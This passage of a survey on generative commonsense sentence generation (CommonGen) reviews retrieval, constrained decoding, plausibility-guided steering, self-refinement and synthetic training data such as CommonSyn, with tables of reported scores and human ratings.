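The Wikipedia experiments partly test the objection, since Wikipedia isn't one of the caption sources. With Wikipedia, EKI-BART gained 2.4 points over plain BART and KFCNet gained 2.5. With everyday text, they gained 3.3 and 8.6. Retrieval therefore seems to help even when it is unlikely to find the original caption, but much of KFCNet's advantage depends on having captions to search. The extra gain may not come from finding the original captions, because captions also describe more relevant scenes and are closer in style to the references.

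A cleaner test would be to rerun the systems after removing from the caption collection every sentence that contains the whole concept set. None of the five teams includes this test in its main results.

Finding a ready-made sentence is a problem for CommonGen as a test of compositional generalisation, because the system no longer has to work out how to combine the concepts. It is still a success for someone who only needs a sensible sentence.

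### Pictures as a source of everyday knowledge

Photographs avoid some of the reporting bias in text, because they show things nobody would bother to mention. *Retrieve, Caption, Generate* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with SAPPHIRE, uses pictures to help BART and T5. Its system, VisCTG, searches Google Images for the concepts, takes up to 30 results and captions each one with a captioning model. It then selects the captions that contain the most concepts and adds them to the input of BART or T5, which receives only text and no images.

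The team needed a search engine that could handle words with several meanings. For "sports", "fan" and "watch", Google returned fans watching a game, while Bing and DuckDuckGo returned wristwatches. ConceptNet had caused the same confusion about "watch", but the other search words helped Google find the right sense.

The researchers tested VisCTG on 360 concept sets from the development data. Crowd workers also compared sentences written with and without the descriptions, for 86 sets per model:

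| Model | SPICE without descriptions | SPICE with descriptions | Raters preferring with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 30.05 | 31.80 | 45% / 33% |
| BART-large | 31.85 | 34.60 | 62% / 18% |
| T5-base | 31.95 | 33.40 | 46% / 33% |
| T5-large | 33.90 | 34.55 | 46% / 34% |

The crowd workers judged overall quality, but a linguist also rated common sense separately for 50 of BART-large's sets. The linguist found VisCTG's sentence more plausible in 16 of them (32%), plain BART's in none, and the two equal in the rest. This is a small sample with only one rater, but it is more direct evidence about plausibility than most of the text-retrieval papers offer.

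The descriptions corrected some typical role errors. For {bench, bus, wait, sit}, T5-base had written "A bus sits on a bench." Given descriptions of pictures that showed people sitting on benches, the model wrote "A man sits on a bench waiting for a bus." But a poor description can also introduce errors. For {bag, put, apple, tree, pick}, plain BART described a man picking apples and putting them in a bag, in a slightly odd order. One of the descriptions was "a person holding a apple in a tree", and VisCTG wrote "A man puts a bag of apples on a tree."

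On the official test, VisCTG with BART-large scored 29.97, slightly above EKI-BART and KG-BART. Feng and colleagues conclude that pictures are a more effective source of knowledge, but the lead is at most 0.4 points, and their BART was already better than the one Lin and colleagues trained. VisCTG also gives the model text, in the form of picture descriptions, so it may help for much the same reasons as retrieved captions. Testing whether the pictures matter would require running the same BART model once with picture descriptions and once with retrieved captions.

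Imagine-and-Verbalize, which plans a scene before writing, uses pictures only in training. About 293,000 of its nearly 1.8 million scene graphs come from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures in which people have labelled the objects and their relations. Wang and colleagues converted these labels to the same format as the graphs from captions and stories. They included the labels because captions mention only the most noticeable parts of a picture, but they warn that the labels may overrepresent facts about where things are and what people can do with them. The full system's gain of 2.9 SPICE points over T5-large comes from all the sources and the planning step together.

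Later work combines the two kinds of retrieval. *MORE* (2024) retrieves both text and images for generative commonsense reasoning. *MMCOMET* (2026) adds pictures to ATOMIC2020, a large collection of everyday facts, producing nearly a million facts with visual evidence. In its experiments, this knowledge consistently helped more than text-only facts or facts written by a language model, especially on tasks that required a lot of reasoning. Those tasks were for systems that work with both pictures and text, so the benefit may be smaller for a model that receives only four words. *MMCOMET* also describes a component that chooses which kind of knowledge to add, and adds none when extra knowledge is unlikely to help.

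## Steering word choice and revising drafts

Retrieved sentences and ConceptNet facts change a model's input before it starts writing. A system can also intervene later, by changing which word the model picks next or by correcting a finished draft. Nearly all such methods make models use more of the required words. There is less evidence that they also make sentences more sensible, and the best of it comes from BOOST.

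### Word requirements as logical clauses

Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, turned the list of required words into a logical formula. Each concept becomes a clause that lists its possible forms. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the frisbee set looks like this:

(dog ∨ dogs) ∧ (frisbee ∨ frisbees) ∧ (catch ∨ catches ∨ caught ∨ catching) ∧ (throw ∨ throws ∨ threw ∨ thrown ∨ throwing)

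NeuroLogic looks for the sentence y with the highest value of

P(y | x) − λ × Σ(1 − Cᵢ)

Here P(y | x) is the model's probability for the sentence y given the concepts x. Cᵢ is 1 if the sentence satisfies clause i and 0 otherwise, so each missing concept adds a penalty of λ.

No computer can check every possible sentence, so NeuroLogic uses a modified beam search. After each word, it records which clauses each unfinished sentence satisfies and keeps only the sentences that rank high in both probability and number of satisfied clauses. It then groups these by which clauses they satisfy and takes the best from each group in turn until the beam is full. Without the groups, the beam could fill up with sentences that all contain the easy words and have no good place left for the hard ones.

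The formula can also forbid words, for example to keep pork out of a recipe. The program drops an unfinished sentence as soon as it contains a forbidden word, because no later word can undo the violation. A required word that is missing can still appear later, and its clause then stays satisfied.

NeuroLogic raised both coverage and SPICE for every fine-tuned model that Lu and colleagues tried, including these four:

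| Model | Coverage, ordinary beam search | Coverage, NeuroLogic | SPICE, ordinary beam search | SPICE, NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.2% | 97.7% | 27.1 | 30.3 |
| T5-large | 89.7% | 98.5% | 29.5 | 30.8 |
| UniLM | 90.5% | 97.8% | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| BART | 95.0% | 98.7% | 30.6 | 31.0 |

The gain for T5-large is probably overstated, since the T5-large that Lin and colleagues trained covered 95.29% of the concepts without being forced to include them. The comparison with older ways of forcing words is more informative. Dynamic beam allocation, which had lowered coverage for some models in the original CommonGen experiments, raised GPT-2's coverage to 97.4% in this comparison but lowered its SPICE score to 26.0. NeuroLogic reached about the same coverage with a score of 30.3, so forcing words into a sentence doesn't have to make it less like a human one.

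NeuroLogic works even on a GPT-2 model that has not been fine-tuned for the task. This model covered only 8.3% of the concepts with ordinary beam search but 96.0% with NeuroLogic. Its SPICE score with NeuroLogic was 31.4, higher than that of the fine-tuned GPT-2.

But "A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it" satisfies all four clauses, so the penalty is zero. Only the model's own probabilities can count against the sentence, and BART's probabilities led to it in the first place. Lu and colleagues didn't collect human ratings of plausibility for their CommonGen sentences. Tian and colleagues collected them for NeuroLogic A*esque, a later version that also estimates how a sentence is likely to continue. It covered 97.2% of the concepts, compared with 90.7% for plain GPT-2, but its common sense rating was only 2.37 out of 4, compared with 2.31 for GPT-2. GeLaTo, the method from *Tractable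 Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, covered 99.3% and was rated 2.45.

### How BOOST steers a model

BOOST uses a plausibility score, the O-Score, to help a language model choose each word. The O-Score checks a sentence's claims against a model of everyday knowledge. It needs a whole sentence, but the language model has to choose "throws" or "catches" before the rest is written. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small helper model to predict the final score from the words written so far.

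GPT-2 first wrote 48 sentences for each concept set, about 1.5 million in total, and Alpaca wrote 10 for each, about 0.3 million in total. A program then gave each sentence its O-Score. In the main version of BOOST, the program also set the score to zero if a required word was missing. The helper read each sentence and learned to predict its final score after every word.

The language model's weights stay frozen, though the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 briefly on CommonGen because it can't follow instructions. The helper is only an eighth to a twelfth of the language model's size.

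When the system writes, it combines the two models' outputs:

q(next word) = p(next word) × R(text with that word) ÷ R(text so far)

Here p is the language model's probability, R is the helper's prediction of the final score, and q is the new probability. Suppose the text so far is "The dog" and there are only two possible next words:

| Next word | Probability | Predicted score | Product | New probability |
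|---|---|---|---|---|
| throws | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1/3 |
| catches | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 2/3 |

The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. R for "The dog" alone should also be 0.54, because that is the average of the two predictions, weighted by the model's original probability for each word. Part of the helper's training keeps its predictions consistent in this way.

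R depends on how a particular model tends to continue a sentence. "A dog throws" could still become "A dog throws up", and the prediction should be higher for a model that often continues it that way. The helper therefore has to learn from the frozen model's own sentences, not from CommonGen's captions.

If we multiply the formula over a whole sentence, all the intermediate predictions cancel out:

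q(sentence) = p(sentence) × score of the sentence ÷ average score

With a perfect helper, a sentence that scores 0.9 would gain twice as much as one that scores 0.45. The steering is therefore fairly gentle, and a nonsensical sentence can still be chosen if the language model gives it a high enough probability. A sentence with a missing word scores zero, so under the formula it should never appear. With GPT-2, however, BOOST covered 96.1% of the concepts, so the helper's predictions were good but not perfect.

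### Human ratings of BOOST

Tian and colleagues tested BOOST on 993 concept sets from CommonGen and on the 993 from CSK-PN, which pair words that don't normally go together. They also trained a second helper whose only goal was to include all the words. These are the average ratings for common sense, from 1 to 4:

| Base model | CommonGen: no helper | Word helper | BOOST | CSK-PN: no helper | Word helper | BOOST |
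|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.54 | 3.10 | 3.14 | 3.28 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.86 | 3.04 | 3.12 | 2.78 | 2.97 | 3.08 |
| Alpaca, briefly fine-tuned | 3.02 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 3.07 | 3.14 | 3.23 |
| Alpaca, no examples | 2.98 | 3.03 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 3.21 | 3.40 |
| Alpaca, a few examples | 3.19 | 3.26 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.37 |

Ratings can be compared only within the same row and dataset. Within these limits, the table separates coverage from plausibility better than any other experiment on this task. The word helper raised CommonGen ratings by 0.09 on average, and BOOST by 0.26. Their concept coverage never differed by more than 0.6 points, so BOOST's extra gain can't come from using more of the concepts. On CSK-PN, the word helper slightly lowered the ratings of two Alpaca versions while raising their coverage.

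A version of BOOST that ignored missing words scored even higher on common sense with GPT-2 (2.64), but its coverage was only 90.9%. Leaving out an awkward word makes it easier to write a sensible sentence.

For {table, dog, game, walk, fireplace}, text-davinci-003 had the dog play a game by the fireplace. BOOST wrote "The dog walked around the table while we played a game by the fireplace." This improvement is typical of what the task requires, having people play the game although the concept set doesn't mention any.

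In a final comparison across base models, the steered GPT-2 got the same rating on CommonGen (3.27) as the briefly fine-tuned Alpaca without steering, although Alpaca is about nine times as large. On CSK-PN, the best version of BOOST got 3.41, behind ChatGPT (3.49), which also won the direct comparison on common sense. Tian and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had probably seen both test sets in training. They couldn't try BOOST on ChatGPT because the method needs the probabilities of all possible next words, which OpenAI didn't provide.

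### Learning the scorer's mistakes

BOOST's helper learns to predict the O-Score, so it also learns the O-Score's errors. For example, the score doesn't account for the order of events, so the helper isn't trained to steer away from sentences that put events in an impossible order.

The choice between average and minimum also matters more here than in evaluation. Tian and colleagues trained the helper on the average score of a sentence's claims, which a model can raise either by removing an absurd claim or by keeping it and adding ordinary ones. The human ratings show that BOOST's sentences improved overall, but not whether errors that the O-Score can't detect became more common. Checking that would require counting each kind of error with and without BOOST.

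Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, discuss this danger for any automatic score used as a training goal. They warn that it is easy to find nonsense that a neural scorer rates highly. To prevent this, they add a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original. When they removed the penalty in a test on film reviews, the model easily got high scores but its text became less natural. BOOST has a similar safeguard because it multiplies the original probabilities, so a high O-Score can't make up for a near-zero probability from the language model.

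### Reinforcement learning with a plausibility reward

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes sentences, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied it to UniLM in *Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance*. Their reward combined coverage with a plausibility score from a GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on ConceptNet. The fine-tuning raised GPT-2's accuracy on a separate test of commonsense judgment from 76.23% to 83.35%.

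The researchers also used guided decoding, which keeps extra unfinished sentences that contain more of the concepts and ranks the finished ones with a similar score. The full system raised coverage from 88.68% to 96.73% and SPICE from 30.0 to 31.4. The plausibility reward contributed very little to this:

| Reward in training | SPICE | SPICE with guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 30.7 |
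| Plausibility only | 30.0 | 31.1 |
| Coverage only | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Both | 30.8 | 31.4 |

One reason may be that Lu and colleagues gave coverage ten times as much weight as plausibility in the combined reward. SPICE also detects nonsense poorly, so the sentences could have improved in ways it missed. Three volunteers did prefer the full system for both fluency and common sense on a sample of 100. But they didn't see sentences from the model trained on coverage alone, so their choices can't show which part of the reward helped.

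The plausibility score can detect some role reversals. For {throw, ball, pitcher, batter}, UniLM wrote that the batter threw the ball to the pitcher, while the full system wrote that the pitcher threw it. The fine-tuned GPT-2 gave the first sentence a perplexity of 38.54 and the second 11.88, where lower means more expected.

### Encouraging related words

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, extended word control from the required words to related ones. Their rule favors any word that is a required concept the sentence still lacks, or that has a link to such a concept in ConceptNet. If "classroom" is still missing, for example, the rule favors "learning" too. The system adds a bonus to the raw score from which the model computes a word's probability:

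new score = old score + α × I × p

I is 1 if the word satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, p is the word's original probability, and α sets the size of the bonus. The standard version uses the strength of the ConceptNet link instead of 1. Because the bonus depends on p, a related word that doesn't fit the sentence gains almost nothing.

With GPT-2, DECIDER covered 97.1% of the concepts and NeuroLogic covered 96.7%. Raters gave both systems nearly the same score for common sense (2.33 and 2.30 out of 3) but found DECIDER's sentences much more informative (2.21 to 1.68). DECIDER's rule uses links of any type, so it can suggest what else belongs in a scene but not who does what.

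Xu and colleagues explain the similar commonsense scores with an example. For {bike, ride, sidewalk, wheel}, NeuroLogic wrote about a woman on a "wheeled bike", which is odd wording but true of bikes. DECIDER wrote that the wheel of a car hit a man who was riding on the sidewalk, and added "police said". This sentence is more informative but describes an unusual scene.

The two systems' papers also show that published scores are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues report a SPICE score of 27.53 for NeuroLogic, but Lu, West and colleagues earlier reported 31.4 in what looks like the same setting. The older figure would put NeuroLogic ahead of DECIDER, which scored 28.52. NeuroLogic's BLEU score is instead higher in the newer paper, at 24.53 compared with 23.5. Scores differ in the same way between the two versions of CommonGen's references, so the papers probably used different versions.

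### A comparison under equal conditions

Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tried to remove such differences by running 12 systems with the same data and measures. Of the eight results they could compare with the original papers, three were higher than first reported and five were lower. One system fell from 95.4% to 50.53%.

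All eight results concern control of sentiment or topic. They are a good reason to distrust comparisons across papers, but they don't show that anyone exaggerated the results for required words. The study did include a separate test with required words, using seven sets of four such as {router, Linux, keyboard, server}:

| System | Texts with all four words in the exact form | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
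| C BART, which inserts and replaces words | 100% | 9.7 |
| Falcon 40B, prompted without examples | 28.8% | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples | 27.6% | 13.2 |
| BOLT, which adjusts word scores | 26.7% | 9.1 |

The fluency score measures how much more probable a text is than its separate words would suggest. C BART always included every required word, but its text was much less fluent than Llama 2's.

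Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently beat general-purpose models, but for including required words, this is clearly true only of C BART. BOLT was no better than the prompted models at including all four exact words. It did slightly better on a measure that also accepts inflected forms, averaging 65.9% coverage against 60.2% for Llama 2. The two prompted models also date from 2023. Qwen 2.5 14B, a newer and much smaller model, used all the concepts in 95.9% of its CommonGen sentences without extra training. The tasks and counting rules differ, but a gap this large suggests that the low scores for prompting are out of date. Lorandi and Belz didn't measure plausibility or test NeuroLogic, BOOST or DECIDER.

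### Correcting a draft with a second model

The alternative to steering is to repair the model's output after it finishes. In *KGR4*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a system that retrieves three captions, writes a draft, corrects it and chooses among several corrected drafts.

The draft comes from a BART model that learned both to edit captions and to copy them. For the copying examples, the researchers replaced one retrieved caption with the correct answer, so the model would learn to recognise a sentence that needs no changes. A setting, λ, controls how much copying counts in training. With copying alone, coverage fell sharply because the best caption often lacks a required concept.

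A second BART then corrects the draft. The researchers took good captions, damaged some of them by repeating a phrase or deleting letters and spaces, and trained the model to restore the originals. It removed about 40% of the repetitions and 50% of the misspellings in KGR4's drafts, such as changing "manin" back to "man in".

This corrector's training data contained no grammatical but absurd sentences, so it was not trained to fix them. Removing the repeated dog from "A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it" would still leave the dog throwing the frisbee. The last step has the same weakness, because it chooses the draft that best matches the concepts using a model trained to tell matching captions from random ones.

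These are the SPICE scores with version 1.0 of the references as the team added each part:

| Part added | SPICE |
|---|---|
| BART alone | 30.6 |
| Extra pretraining on captions | 33.1 |
| Retrieved captions | 36.6 |
| Training to edit and copy | 38.3 |
| Extra training examples made from retrieved captions | 39.2 |
| Correction | 39.4 |
| Choice among drafts | 39.7 |

Correction and choice together add 0.5 of the 9.1 points. Most of the rest comes from captions, and the collection includes several of the sources of CommonGen's concept sets. With version 1.1, KGR4 scored 33.56, slightly below KFCNet. The paper gives no human ratings.

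### Correcting a draft with the same model

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for everything. It writes a draft, criticises it and writes a new version, for up to four rounds. Each new version takes into account all the earlier drafts and criticisms:

new draft = M(instructions, task, draft 0, criticism 0, …, draft t, criticism t)

The prompt for the language model, M, includes examples of criticism that names a specific fault and a way to fix it. The method needs no further training, so it also works with models whose probabilities are not public.

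The team tested it on CommonGen-Hard, where a sentence has to include 20 to 30 concepts instead of three to five. The score is coverage:

| Model | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 45% |

Average concept coverage rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one revision, then to 46.7% and 49.7% after the second and third. Madaan and colleagues attribute the large gains to the many chances to miss a concept in the first draft. This also makes the test a poor guide to ordinary CommonGen, where current models miss few concepts. The coverage scores don't measure whether the sentences made sense, which the researchers compared separately in an appendix. Few ordinary scenes involve 30 unrelated things, so fitting in more of them can easily make a sentence stranger.

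*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the sentences often grew longer with each round. One described a motorcycle owner who "performed a quick tricep kiss on the dance floor's central axis". The model's criticism didn't mention the kiss. It listed only missing concepts, including "walk", although the sentence began with "Walking". A short program would have checked for missing concepts more accurately.

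### Whether models notice their own nonsense

A model must detect a commonsense failure before it can correct it. A missing word is easy to find by comparing the sentence with the concept list, but no such list exists for plausibility. In this respect, commonsense errors are more like the math errors that Madaan and colleagues also studied, which models could sometimes fix but rarely found. Self-Refine improved math accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

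Those models are old, and newer ones do notice some errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' solutions to math problems. Every model tested corrected some of them without being told to look, but all except R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, still became noticeably less accurate. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to notice than a model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also reports a blind spot in language models' self-correction.

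Neither result settles the question for everyday scenes. A current model will probably flag a sentence about a dog throwing a frisbee when it reads one, but it might miss the same sentence in its own draft. No test of this appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Researchers could show a model the same mix of implausible and sensible sentences twice, presented once as its own drafts and once as someone else's. They would need to count both the errors it fixes and the sensible sentences it makes worse, since a model that flags every sentence would catch every error.

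## Choosing a remedy for current models

Most of the remedies in the last three sections date from 2020 to 2023, and many supply knowledge that small models lacked. Current models are trained on far more text than any retrieval collection for this task contains. Yu and colleagues gave their system over 20 million short documents. Even at 100 words each, that is about two billion words, while current models train on trillions. Retrieval might still help a model use knowledge it otherwise fails to apply, but a gain for T5 in 2021 is weak evidence that a current model would also improve.

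### Retrieval with GPT-4

*MORE* includes a small test with larger models. The researchers took 500 concept sets from CommonGen's test data and asked the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a short sentence for each that was consistent with common sense. In one condition, GPT-4 also received one image and one text snippet that Bing had returned for the concepts.

| Model | Help in the prompt | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
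|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22.97 | 27.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | Three examples | 28.35 | 29.13 |
| GPT-4 | None | 28.53 | 30.53 |
| GPT-4 | Three examples | 30.00 | 29.05 |
| GPT-4 | One image and one text | 19.86 | 26.20 |

Adding search results lowered GPT-4's SPICE score by 4.3 points. The researchers didn't test them with GPT-3.5. In 2021, Wang and colleagues had gained 3.5 points by adding retrieved sentences to T5, so GPT-4 may already have contained enough knowledge, and the search results perhaps only interfered.

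However, GPT-4's extra material was also worse. The 2021 system searched captions and ranked the results, while GPT-4 received unsorted results from the open web. Similar results also hurt a small model, T5-base, whose score fell from 30.95 to 29.95 when the researchers put Bing's text snippets in front of the concepts. GPT-4's drop may therefore have more to do with the quality of the search results than with how much GPT-4 knows.

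The researchers' own system, which learns to pick out useful results and ignore the rest, did gain from Bing. It raised SPICE by 0.99 points for T5-base, 0.72 for T5-large and 0.70 for the larger OPT 2.7B. The results had to match the concepts. When the researchers trained the T5-base version on results for other concept sets, it scored 30.73, slightly less than T5-base alone. This control, of a kind the KG-BART study lacked, suggests that relevant outside material can help a little.

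A one-point gain is small compared with what earlier teams got from captions, but much of their gain may have come from finding the captions the test items were made from. *MORE* reports that a program copying the top result of an ordinary keyword search over captions scores 33.47 on SPICE with version 1.1 of the references. DKMR², the best retrieval system on the archived leaderboard, scores 34.59.

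More recent evidence is also inconclusive. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues got mixed results in 2025 when they gave small open models a few sentences of context.

### A lower score with an equally sensible sentence

GPT-4's lower score doesn't show that its sentences made less sense. SPICE falls whenever a sentence mentions things that the human writers didn't. The score is twice the number of matching items, divided by the combined number of items in the output and the references. Suppose the references for the frisbee set contain 20 items, and GPT-4's sentence contains five that all match:

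2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 0.40

Now suppose a web page about a frisbee contest leads GPT-4 to add the dog's breed, the town and the prize. None of these is in the references:

2 × 5 ÷ (8 + 20) = 0.36

These invented numbers give a loss of about four points, close to the actual loss, even though the dog still catches and the person still throws. BLEU-4 would also fall, because the added words create word sequences that don't appear in the reference sentences.

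GPT-4's sentences may also have become worse. It could have left out concepts or copied something irrelevant, and nobody rated the sentences for plausibility. The researchers give one example of GPT-4 writing nonsense without any retrieved material, which isn't enough to tell how often this happened. Given {decorate, music, background, tree}, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote sentences in which music decorates the tree.

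### CommonSyn: new training sentences

If a model already has the knowledge, better examples of the task may help more than additional facts. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published CommonSyn, a set of 83,184 training sentences written by the language model Qwen 2.5 72B.

The first step produces new concept sets. A program picks two concepts at random from a CommonGen training set, and Qwen adds one to three more that could belong to the same everyday scene. Given "bicycle" and "ride", for example, it might add "path". The two seed concepts reduce repetition. When Qwen invented 20,000 sets from scratch, they contained only 805 different concepts, compared with 4,260 when it started from seeds.

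Qwen then writes 12 sentences for each set, four with each of three prompts. One prompt includes five random CommonGen examples and asks for a single sentence. Another asks for four different sentences at once. The third asks Qwen to explain how the concepts are connected and then write a sentence. No sentence may exceed 22 words, and a program discards sentences that leave out any of the concepts.

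The next step is a plausibility filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rates every sentence from 1 to 10 for common sense, grammar and use of the concepts. The program drops sentences rated below 4, the ratings that the instructions assign to sentences that are implausible, ungrammatical or don't use the concepts meaningfully.

The last step selects for variety. Each sentence s gets an embedding e(s), and its variety score is

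variety(s) = 1 − average of cos(e(s), e(t))

where t runs over the other sentences for the same concept set. The program keeps up to eight sentences per set with the highest scores. It then calculates variety again, this time against the sentences for all the sets, adds the plausibility rating on an equal scale, and keeps the sentences with the highest totals.

### Results for 11 models

The team fine-tuned 11 open models on CommonSyn and, for comparison, on CommonGen's own training data. GPT-4o then compared their sentences with human ones. These are the win+tie rates for six of the models:

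| Model | Before training | After CommonGen | After CommonSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.8% | 26.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 31.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.9% | 32.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.2% | 38.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.2% | 35.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.9% | 40.3% | 53.6% |

CommonSyn gave the best result for all 11 models. CommonGen's data raised the rate for five models, lowered it for five and left one unchanged. The three models that started above 40% each lost between 6.7 and 10.4 points.

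Zhang and colleagues also report an overall score, but it isn't comparable with scores on the CommonGen-lite leaderboard. Their score is the win+tie rate multiplied by coverage, while the leaderboard also multiplies by the share of sentences that use each concept as the right part of speech. The two evaluations also use different judges. Qwen 2.5 14B reaches 49.9 after CommonSyn, and GPT-4 has 45.11 on the leaderboard, but GPT-4 would have 49.1 without the part-of-speech factor.

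### Why the older training data can hurt

CommonGen's training sentences are captions, and a model that trains on them seems to learn to write captions. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B had to explain why it is false that sugar makes coffee sour. It wrote "The image shows sugar is added to make coffee sour", although there was no image. When it had to finish a story about a woman who had just closed a mystery novel, it described the book's cover. The damage was large on all three of the other writing tasks that the team tried:

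| Task for Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | After CommonGen | After CommonSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why a statement is false (win+tie) | 75.3% | 41.7% | 78.9% |
| Guessing what happened between two events (win+tie) | 54.6% | 25.9% | 61.1% |
| Ending a story (win+tie) | 87.2% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| Answering commonsense questions (accuracy) | 63.8% | 60.1% | 63.7% |

The size of the concept sets may also matter. Most concept sets in CommonGen's training data are smaller than those in its test data, which have four or five concepts. Just over half of CommonSyn's sets are that size. Training on CommonGen lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's coverage from 92.3% to 88.6%, as one might expect if the model had been trained mostly on sets of three concepts.

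It is less clear that the captions damaged the models' common sense. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote "Dog throws the Frisbee for another dog to catch" after CommonGen training, but it had also written about a dog throwing a frisbee before any fine-tuning, so this example doesn't show that the captions caused the error.

BART and T5 needed CommonGen's captions because they couldn't do the task without examples. A current model can follow a written instruction, so the captions are less useful to it and more likely to make its output worse.

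### Other explanations for the gains

Part of CommonSyn's advantage over the untrained models probably comes from length, since the judge prefers short sentences. Llama 3.1 8B, which had been wordy, gained 28.3 points from CommonSyn, while Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 5.5. On the three other writing tasks, where every version of Llama had a 22-word limit, CommonSyn raised Llama's win+tie rate by only 1.4 to 6.5 points. This pattern is consistent with CommonSyn helping Llama mainly by shortening its output, though smaller gains are also to be expected on tasks that a model hasn't trained for.

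Much of CommonSyn's lead over CommonGen could come from its closer resemblance to the test, without any improvement in common sense. Its training sentences average 14.2 words, compared with 10.5 for CommonGen and 13.3 for the human test sentences. CommonSyn is also closer to the test in the number of concepts, and it contains full sentences where CommonGen has many fragments. A preference for short sentences can't easily explain the lead, because CommonSyn's sentences are longer. The question-answering results also suggest that common sense didn't improve, since accuracy was 63.8% for the untrained model and 63.7% for the one trained on CommonSyn.

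The team also used language models at every stage. Qwen wrote the data, Gemini filtered it and GPT-4o judged the results. The team chose a separate judge so that no model would rate its own work, although one passage of the paper names GPT-4o as the filter, probably by mistake. Even separate models may favor the same smooth style or miss the same errors. The smaller models may also have improved simply because they copied a much larger one.

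The benefit of the plausibility filter is uncertain too. Llama 3.1 8B had a win+tie rate of 50.0% when trained on all the sentences from the three prompts, and 47.3% when trained on the final CommonSyn data, which had been filtered and selected for variety. The unfiltered collection was also larger, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no evidence that filtering led to sentences the judge preferred.

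A better test would have all the versions write sentences of the same length for difficult concept sets, and have people count the nonsensical ones without knowing which version wrote them. It should include a model that has not been fine-tuned, with a length limit and a few good examples in its prompt, because this alternative to fine-tuning takes the least work.

### Variety and nonsense

Selecting for variety lowered the win+tie rate because there is a trade-off between variety and plausibility. A model can keep its output plausible by writing the same ordinary sentence every time. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote four almost identical sentences about a pitcher throwing the ball to the batter. All four made sense, but they are of little use to somebody who wants four different scenes.

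The three prompts for CommonSyn show the trade-off. In this table, variety is 100 times the average of one minus the cosine similarity between a model's sentences for the same concepts:

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Win+tie rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 35.1 |
| One sentence at a time | 53.1% | 24.6 |
| Four sentences at once | 44.6% | 36.3 |
| Explanation first | 43.4% | 32.0 |
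| CommonSyn | 47.3% | 34.2 |

Someone who needs only one sensible sentence per set would do better with the data from the first prompt than with CommonSyn itself.

High variety can also be a sign of nonsense. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* tested 12 measures of variety, partly on sentences meant to be absurd. GPT-4-turbo wrote four sensible and four nonsensical sentences for each CommonGen test set. In one nonsensical sentence, a frisbee throws a dog "sky-high so it could catch the stars". The nonsensical sentences used all the concepts more often than the sensible ones (95.4% to 86.5%), but their win+tie rate was 1.3%, compared with 58.7%.

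On the measure in the table above, the nonsense scored 42.0 for variety and the sensible sentences only 26.8. This is as expected, because a frisbee can do many more absurd things than ordinary ones. Across all 12 measures, the nonsense scored higher on seven, tied on two and scored lower on three.

The study recommends measures based on meaning, like this one, over measures that count shared words. This measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two groups of sentences was more varied in 76.9% of cases, compared with 48.4% for a common word-based measure. But the researchers only compared sensible groups with sensible ones and bad groups with bad ones, so the agreement doesn't show that the measure can tell useful variety from nonsense. The average scores suggest that it can't.

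The same problem appears in the CommonSyn results, where the untrained Llama 3.2 1B had the highest variety of any model (49.7) but a win+tie rate of 6.0%. It makes sense to discard implausible sentences before measuring variety. CommonSyn's filter follows this order, which may be its main benefit even if it doesn't raise the win+tie rate.

### What to try first

A sensible start is to run the model on a few hundred of the concept sets it will actually face and label the errors by hand. A model that leaves out words needs a different remedy from one that swaps roles, and a model that rarely does either may need none. After that, the choice depends mainly on how much access the user has to the model:

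| Access | Main error | First remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Missing words | Check with a program, name the missing words and ask again | Experiments with older models show that revision raises coverage; using a program to find the gaps is an inference |
| Text output only | Swapped roles or absurd scenes | Have a separate judge reject implausible sentences, and ask for new ones | Inference |
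| Text output only | Unfamiliar object or wrong sense of a word | Add one checked sentence about a similar scene | Experiments with older models; an inference for current ones |
| Probabilities of all next words | Missing words | Use decoding that rewards required words, such as NeuroLogic | Experiments with older models |
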